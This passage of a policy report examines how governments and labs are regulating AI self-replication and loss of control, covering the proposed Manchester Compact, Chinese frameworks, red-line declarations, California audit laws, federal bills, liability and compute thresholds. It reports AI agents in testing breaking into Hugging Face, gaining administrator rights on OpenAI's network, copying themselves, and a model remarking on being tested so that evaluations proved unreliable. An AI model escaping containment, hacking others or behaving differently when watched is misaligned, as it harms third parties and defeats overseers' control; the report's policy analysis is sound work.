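### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on AI safety, for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The day before, AISI had written to him that AI capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though this remained highly uncertain. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) includes a transcript of Burnham reading this out to a parliamentary committee. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable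 evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
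- **Transparency:** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's list does not mention self-replication, but an escaped model would violate the first guardrail because nobody could step in. The second would cover escapes that hurt no one, a gap in the American laws, if they counted as "incidents", but the UK government has not yet defined that word. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

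The government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order makes some sense because the most important developers are abroad. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, so even if Burnham gets the compact, the UK will still need a statute to make a developer report an escape. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

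### China: explicit warnings, narrower rules

Chinese official guidance has named self-replication since September 2024, when the national standards committee for cybersecurity published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework raised the possibility that AI would one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Ethical norms issued in 2021 by an expert committee under the science ministry had already called for AI to remain under human control at all times, which is almost exactly what Burnham proposed five years later.

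The framework and the norms are non-binding guidance for companies and the committees that write technical standards. A company that ignores them faces no penalty.

China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These checks focus on a system's output, such as banned political content or discriminatory answers. The rules expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They would therefore not apply if an agent escaped from an internal test at a Chinese company, much as the EU's AI Act arguably does not apply to an unreleased model.

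Two broader Chinese rules come closer to addressing the risk. An article on AI in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives developers no specific duty to prevent replication. Since November 2025, organisations that run computer networks have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's network, the company might have to report the attack, even if the agent's developer did not.

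The most detailed Chinese limits come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute whose researchers observed agents copying themselves to keep a service running. In July 2025, it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Users of the framework analyse a danger such as self-replication by examining the environment in which a model runs, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible. These correspond roughly to the opportunity, propensity and capability that an escape would require.

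The framework sets two thresholds. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a "red line" marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. Below the yellow line, developers can deploy a model routinely while monitoring it. Between the lines, they should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. Beyond the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both. In the laboratory's first assessment, also from July 2025, most models stayed below the yellow line for self-replication. Some reasoning models crossed it, but none crossed the red line.

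On paper, this framework treats self-replication more strictly than Anthropic's and OpenAI's current frameworks do, but it is also voluntary. The laboratory can suspend its own work but cannot order Alibaba to do the same.

### What governments and scientists have agreed

The table lists the six main international texts by date. The last, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May. None of the six provides for inspections or penalties.

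| Text | Who agreed | What they agreed about control or replication |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Problems of control are a substantial risk, and countries urgently need to understand them better |
| Beijing statement, International Dialogues on AI Safety, March 2024 | Leading Chinese and Western AI scientists, as individuals | AI should not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans approve and help |
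| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | Replication without human permission could pose severe risks |
| UN General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | All UN members, without a vote | The UN will set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations | Governments should agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 |
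| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries | Researchers should work out clear red lines for loss of control |

The US and China, the two most important countries for such an agreement, both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it commits them to little more than research and cooperation. It did have some influence on law, since the preamble to the EU's AI Act repeats its wording on "unintended issues of control".

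Governments came closer to setting a limit at the Seoul summit. Ministers listed "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission" among the abilities that could make a model severely dangerous. They also planned to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris statement, which the UK did not sign, contained no such thresholds and focused mainly on inclusivity and sustainability.

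The UN's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel, over the objection of the United States. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI and may not prescribe policy. The resolution set the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, but neither the dialogues nor the panel can ban anything.

The organisers of the Global Call launched it during the General Assembly's annual meeting, and Lord Clement-Jones told the Lords that he had signed it. The call does not specify the red lines, though its supporting material suggests self-replication as one candidate. A month before the call's deadline, Burnham was still describing his four principles as "the start of a conversation".

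The Singapore Consensus has an unusually broad set of contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as people from AISI, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy. But they describe their agreement as scientific and "not a policy document". They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

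### Would a red line on self-replication work?

A ban on self-replication is simple to state, and it is hard to object to because no honest business needs software that copies itself onto strangers' computers. It could also apply earlier than the American reporting rules, which mostly apply only after someone has been hurt. A model's first unauthorised copy would breach the ban, when there might still be only one affected machine.

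In the Lords debate, Baroness Harding cited the 14-day limit on embryo research as an encouraging precedent. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed in 1984 that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for longer than that, and the limit has lasted for 40 years. At first it did not restrict researchers, because they could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days.

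The 14-day rule also has the three things a red line needs: an agreed test, a way to verify compliance and a penalty for violations. The test is a count of days, which anyone can do. The British law that adopted the rule in 1990 created an authority to license and inspect laboratories, and breaking the rule is a crime. A red line on self-replication has none of these so far, and by some definitions AI systems have already crossed it.

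The first problem is defining the red line for self-replication. Seven months after the Fudan researchers announced that two models had crossed it, the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that none of the newer models it tested had crossed the laboratory's own red line. Both findings may be correct, because the two groups defined the line differently. A treaty that didn't specify the test would make the same disagreement likely between governments.

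Another difficulty is that the Beijing statement, taken literally, prohibits an ability. The scientists wrote that no AI system should be *able* to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The open-weight models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests arguably have that ability already, at least against poorly defended machines.

If the line instead prohibits the act, Palisade's models did not cross it, because researchers had told them to replicate. That is sensible for a safety test, but a criminal gang that tells a model to spread has also given explicit human approval. The rule would have to specify *whose* approval counts, such as the machine owners'. It would also have to permit routine engineering, such as adding copies of a service on its operator's own computers.

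Supporters can fairly reply that principles often come before definitions and that scientists can supply the details later, but progress has been slow. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao all signed the Beijing statement and sat on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. More than two years after Beijing, they and their colleagues still list "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" as research to be done.

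Verification would be difficult even with an agreed test, because a model that recognises the test may hide what it can do. The Singapore Consensus cites an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research. The model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of its alignment. Inspectors would also need access to unreleased models, which companies and governments guard closely. The Singapore Consensus suggests research into hardware that would let a company or a state prove it was keeping a commitment without revealing its secrets, but no such hardware is ready to support a treaty.

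The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it in 1972. But a state has less reason to cheat on an agreement about self-replication, because a model that escapes everyone's control is no use to the state that built it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues make a similar case for sharing safety research, which they compare to Boeing and Airbus cooperating on aviation safety. The argument is weaker for companies. They don't want to lose control of a model either, but they profit from the skills that replication requires.

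Neither the Beijing statement nor the Global Call specifies what should happen after a violation. The Shanghai laboratory's framework does, but it is voluntary. A government could order a company to stop using a model whose weights are still private. The same order would come too late for an open-weight model, so a useful red line would have to apply before release.

A line can have some value without any of this. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They announced no way to verify compliance, but each country can now hold the other to a public statement. The G20 might be able to agree on a similar statement about self-replication, which would be worth having even though it would not stop a careless developer.

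A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Governments could forbid developers to let a model install a working copy of itself on any machine without the machine owner's consent, and require them to report any such copy immediately. Investigators could establish whether a copy existed and whether the owner had agreed without measuring the model's capabilities. The rule would miss well-hidden copies, and criminals would ignore it. But it would clearly define at least one event to report under the Manchester Compact's promise of quick incident reporting.

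## What new duties and bans have been proposed?

Proposals for new rules range from earlier reporting of incidents to prison sentences for building the most dangerous models. By December 2026, only two of them had become law, both in California. The proposals target different conditions for an escape that leads to loss of control: the model's capability, its propensity, its opportunity, and the survival of its copies.

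| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Condition it mainly acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting dangerous conduct before anyone is hurt | Proposals to strengthen existing laws | Survival, through earlier warning |
| Independent investigations of why agents misbehave | METR's request to AI companies | Propensity |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors | California laws, signed in September 2026 | Opportunity |
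| Mandatory standards and testing in California | State recommendations, November 2026 | Opportunity |
| Great American AI Act, on licensed auditors | Discussion draft in the US House, June 2026 | Opportunity |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | US Senate bill, introduced in 2025 | Capability and propensity |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Opportunity |
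| Cap on AI that designs its successors | State recommendation in California, November 2026 | Capability |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress, introduced in September 2026 | Capability |
| AI LEAD Act, on legal standards for AI products | US Senate bill, introduced in 2025 | Opportunity, through developers' incentives |

### Reports before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena's broader reporting duty would apply even if nobody had been injured. It would give an escaped model's copies less time to multiply unnoticed, though it would not stop the model from escaping. In the earlier example of a hundred copies that double every four days, there would be about 240 copies to find if the warning came on day 5 and about 18,000 if it came on day 30.

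In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a narrower change, extending SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to watch these models for anything that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's secrets. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections throughout development against models that get around a company's internal security. Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by AI agents.

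The word "could" in OpenAI's request improves on current law because it would cover conduct that had not yet hurt anyone. But the definition describes a break-in, so it would not cover every escape. A model could copy its weights to servers it had rented without bypassing anyone else's security or touching anyone else's secrets. The definition would also leave out what OpenAI's agents did when they gained administrator rights on the company's own research network, because no third party was involved.

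Critics were suspicious of OpenAI's new position. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider gave the cynical reading that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models' hacking ability and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it.

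But a company's selfish motives don't make its proposal bad. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill and mocked its account of them, still welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers, and that it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. A binding rule would also apply to competitors that would never accept it voluntarily. The critics' suspicion is most useful as a reason to read the wording closely, because OpenAI's definition covers the kind of attack that a victim may discover anyway but misses events that only the developer can see.

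OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. In November, the state government was still recommending broader incident reporting.

### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

Finding out why an agent did something takes longer than reporting what it did. In the week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

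The investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had appeared suddenly. They would also ask whether agents had deceived people or colluded with each other, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. This proposal deals most directly with propensity. If training taught agents to look for ways around impossible tasks, a stronger sandbox would not remove that tendency, and the next model may find another way out.

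METR says investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less access, and their remit did not cover the role of training.

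The practical objection is that such investigations would be slow and expensive and would expose trade secrets. METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and a company might have trained a new model by then. To reduce the delay, METR proposes a narrower first investigation that quickly gives the public the basic facts. Protecting trade secrets is less of an obstacle than it was, since Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their findings, subject to redactions.

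The objection that METR's plan depends on the companies' consent is harder to answer. A company with an especially embarrassing incident has the most reason to refuse or to limit the questions. A law could let investigators demand evidence, as American transport accident investigators can, but METR's request does not create that power.

### Auditors and minimum standards

Several proposals would have outsiders check a company's precautions before anything goes wrong. In *Control Failure*, Blaine Dillingham, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that such checks cannot wait until a model is ready for release. The attack on Hugging Face took place during internal testing, which, Dillingham writes, "almost no law is built to see". A regulator that approved AI models before release, as drug regulators approve medicines, would have acted too late to prevent it.

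California took a first step in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI models for safety and risk. According to a California Assembly analysis written before the signing, the bill would create a state commission to write and publish standards. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version, describes minimum standards for audits that other state laws require.

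The two laws therefore cover who may audit AI companies and how, but they do not seem to require any company to be audited. The governor's office describes them as a framework and a registry, and two months later it recommended making independent testing mandatory. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests, however, that the laws already require audits.

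That recommendation is part of *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report published on 18 November. Newsom ordered the report in a September executive order. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The report also recommends emergency shutdown powers.

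None of this binds anyone until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The strongest argument against mandatory standards is that nobody yet knows what they should require. The UK's AISI found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, so a company could meet every standard and still lose control of a model. But much of containment is ordinary engineering that an auditor can check, such as whether the test environment is connected to the internet, whether monitors cover unreleased models, and how long staff need to stop a run. Checking for an internet connection could have prevented the break-ins during Irregular's tests,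 where people had left one open. It would not have revealed the unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents used.

Auditors may also be too lenient if the companies they inspect choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities while being paid by the issuers, and many of those securities later collapsed. AB 1405's independence rules are supposed to reduce this danger, but their effect will depend on the details and how strictly the state enforces them.

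A draft federal law would create a similar market for auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June 2026. Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI (Obernolte and Trahan 2026). According to Dillingham, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license private auditors. They would have access to developers' internal work, report to the government, and carry out two audits a year unless the centre's director asked for more.

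Dillingham considers this far too few and wants the law to require continuous monitoring of internal development. The evidence supports part of this complaint. Anthropic reported in June that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every four months. At that pace, it would grow 2.8-fold between one audit and the next. At OpenAI, about ten weeks passed between the first deliberate note on a message board and the discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so these events could have begun and ended between two audits.

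On the other hand, an auditor does not have to be present during an attack to help prevent it. A routine visit in the spring could have revealed that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that later led the attack. Continuous monitoring would catch more, but auditors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things as the company does. (Dillingham also mentions industry bodies that regulate their own members, as in finance, as another possible model.)

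### Testing by the federal government

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a government programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. Legisletter's *S. 2938* says the programme would assess the chance of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as hiding true capabilities from human operators. The programme would also develop containment protocols and assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent.

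The programme would be in the Department of Energy, which already runs national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Within 360 days, the department would have to give Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a supportive review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, praises the focus on catastrophic risks and notes that the options under study would include nationalisation.

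The bill defines an adverse incident broadly enough to include major harm to labour markets and economic competition as well as loss of control. A programme with so many subjects might neglect the most dangerous ones. This breadth would be a serious fault in a reporting rule for companies, but it does less harm in a research plan because officials can set priorities. The bill had received no floor debate by June 2026. An outline for a wider AI bill from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a similar evaluation programme.

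### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

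Newsom has accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". The commitments are voluntary, so a company that broke them would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so auditors may at first have no common standard to apply.

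The accord's main advantage is speed. Its auditors should be in place three months after the signing, while mandatory audits in Illinois start in 2028 and California has not yet passed an audit requirement. The accord also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice. A later law could turn the accord's standards into legal duties.

### A cap on AI that builds its successors

California's November report also recommends that the state be able to cap "recursive self-improvement", which it describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. The cap is meant to slow the growth of the capabilities an escape would require. It might also affect models' propensity to escape, since Anthropic has warned that misalignment could compound from one generation of models to the next.

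AI can speed up AI research long before it does the research alone. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A cap that applied only to research without human input would not have covered this work, because people were still involved. A company could also avoid such a cap by having an employee approve each step.

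If the cap instead applied to any use of AI that speeds up research, it would cover routine work at every leading company. The state could avoid both extremes by limiting something measurable, such as the computing power a company lets AI systems use for experiments no person has reviewed. California's report also calls for more transparency about automated AI research, and regulators would need that information to choose a sensible limit.

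Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wants a federal ban on recursive self-improvement. He has called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the next Congress and thinks it could win some Republican support.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently ban both systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks and systems capable of destroying humanity or stripping it of power, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

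The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so its length would depend partly on how quickly a future Congress funded the department. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and the department's approval before deploying a new system.

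The most immediate effect might come from another part of the bill. As Reason quotes it, the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. This would include use inside a company. The listed traits include the capacity to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
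- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

The last three come from Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The hacking trait alone could cover a model that spreads by breaking into other machines, as Palisade's agents did. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, write in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorized cyberattacks".

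Reason argues mainly that the bill would outlaw AI systems that already exist. The sponsors themselves said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists. Reason also objects that the bill would punish developers for what a system could do, even if it had done no harm.

Reason is right that the list would cover current models, at least as the sponsors describe them. That makes "superintelligence ban" a misleading name for the bill. But banning a dangerous capability before it causes harm is not unusual, and the sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A ban in advance also makes more sense for escape than for most risks, because punishing a developer afterwards does not recover the copies. The stronger part of Reason's objection is that the list is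 imprecise. Even quite weak models sometimes deceive people, so a court would need to know how much deception, and what kind, would bring a model under the ban.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) opposes the ban because more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and says he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. His reply answers only part of the objection, since the pause would affect the most capable general models, which may be among the most useful for research.

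Others worry that a pause in one country would let competitors elsewhere catch up. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but the domestic pause would begin without waiting for either. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credits the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wants "a more measured approach". In September, he called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between the US and China.

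Supporters of a ban think waiting is the greater danger. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the American bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a UK bill has the same aim.

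Even if perfectly enforced, a ban on superintelligence would not prevent every escape, because a model does not have to outperform people at most tasks to copy itself. The bill's list of precursor traits would do more to prevent escapes than the ban in its title.

### Who is liable when nobody ordered the break-in?

A person who tells an AI agent to break into a company's computers can be prosecuted much like any other hacker. Responsibility is less clear if nobody gave that order, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act targets intentional break-ins. One of its offences covers reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional. Prosecutors can charge a company for what its employees do, but they would usually have to show that an employee had the required intent.

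OpenAI's staff intended their agents to hack only the targets in the test. If employees learned that agents were attacking a real company and deliberately let them continue, a prosecutor could argue that the employees intended the later break-ins. OpenAI's staff are not known to have realised before 20 July that their agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The criminal penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A violation is reckless if a person knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. The maximum sentence would be 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty". Covering recklessness would avoid the need to find someone who wanted the harm, but Reason counts it among the bill's faults. It is also hard to judge whether a risk was reckless when experts disagree about how likely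 an escape is.

Victims can also sue for negligence, which does not require intent. The victim has to show that the developer owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused a loss. After the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen a break-in during testing. But most of the evidence about its precautions would be in its own records. American courts also often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as one. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but it excludes claims over negligently designed software.

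More than one company may be at fault, as in the break-ins that followed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In a negligence case, a court might have to divide responsibility between the developer and the testing company. A contract between them could determine which company pays in the end, but it would not normally take away the victim's right to sue.

Two federal proposals would change the civil rules. One, the AI LEAD Act, was introduced in the Senate in September 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties and would set legal standards for advanced AI products, according to the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *AI LEAD Act of 2025*. If those standards treated an unsafe model as a defective product, victims could base their claims on the model's design without having to prove what any employee intended.

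Senator Marsha Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would create a duty of care for AI developers. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes it as a duty to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm "to users". That wording suits someone harmed by a chatbot they were using, but it fits an escape badly because the victims may never have used the model. For example, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, whose losses did not come from using an OpenAI product. A duty to everyone a model could foreseeably harm would cover such cases.

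Legislators could go further and make developers pay for the harm an escaped model causes even if the developers were careful. American law often treats owners of wild animals this way, making them pay for the damage an escaped tiger does however good its cage was. Victims would not need to prove what went wrong inside the company, and developers would have a reason to improve containment beyond the legal minimum. The objection is that this could make useful research too expensive and punish a careful company as much as a careless one. Supporters could answer that a careful company should have fewer escapes and so pay less often.

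No such rule works fully if the damage is larger than the developer can pay. Compulsory insurance would help. Dillingham mentions proposals to make AI companies pay premiums based on risk audits, as in the nuclear industry. An insurer that had to pay for an escape would want to inspect the sandbox first, and it could charge more or refuse cover if it found a weakness. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there has not yet been an escape.

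## Can the rules reach small and freely downloadable models?

The rules now in force barely reach small and freely downloadable models. The American state laws and the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train. The small models that might one day spread across household devices need far less computation to train. Many are also open-weight, so nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them.

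### Why legislators count computing operations

A law about dangerous models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before they are trained, since a model can escape during training or testing. Nobody can measure a model's abilities that early, but its developer plans and pays for the computation in advance. Other things being equal, more computation usually makes a model more capable, and only rich companies can afford the largest training runs. A threshold based on training computation is therefore fairly easy to apply and spares most small developers.

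California's SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. It was the first American legislation to use such a threshold, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). President Biden's 2023 executive order had used the same figure. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

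California also added a revenue test to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", according to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis. The threshold was then $100 million a year, and legislators later raised it to $500 million.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation from its size and the amount of text it learned from, which developers count in tokens. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives the standard rule:

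Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with 30 billion parameters. Alibaba has said that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which is a generous amount for a model of this size:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

This is 65% of the EU's threshold and 6.5% of California's. The developer would need to train the model on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 556 trillion to reach California's. The estimate leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, which also count under SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Enough later training could push this model over the EU's threshold, but crossing California's would take more than 14 times as much computation as the original run.

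A large model can take less computation to train than a small one. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as for the 30-billion-parameter model in the example.

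### Which models and developers the laws still cover

Zhou and Freeman think models with 30 billion parameters or fewer may soon replicate on household devices. Such models would almost certainly not be frontier models under the state laws. California legislators chose to exclude models below the threshold, and a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly lists this exclusion among the changes they made to address opponents' concerns.

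More surprisingly, many of the most capable models may fall below the threshold too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10²⁶ operations, while Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 took fewer.

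The state laws can apply to a company without applying to all of its models. In California, anyone who has trained or started to train even one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, as the National Law Review explains. But most of the duties concern only frontier models. For example, all four kinds of critical safety incident involve a frontier model. If Nesov is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic, but Anthropic would not have to report a critical safety incident if Claude Opus 4.7 deceived the company, copied out its own weights and caused someone's death.

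The California definition also leaves out most people who adapt someone else's model. The original training run counts towards the adapted model's total, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations themselves. A criminal gang that retrained a downloaded model to copy itself to other computers would be breaking other laws, but it would have no duties under SB 53. A company could also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. The large model's training probably would not count towards the small model's total.

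The EU's AI Act is more flexible. A company can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. But the Act's definition of systemic risk requires capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model small enough to run on television boxes would hardly meet that condition, even if it could spread.

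### A threshold that goes out of date

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approves of SB 53's narrow scope but warns that a fixed threshold will miss efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones. It says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the executive order in October 2023 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ in December 2026.

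Growing budgets, by contrast, bring more models under the laws. An article on JD Supra cites a forecast of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. Even so, the laws could miss some dangerous models.

A lower threshold is one possible remedy. In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually cover much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he added on 30 November that 10²⁵ was about one-hundredth of the level of leading models.

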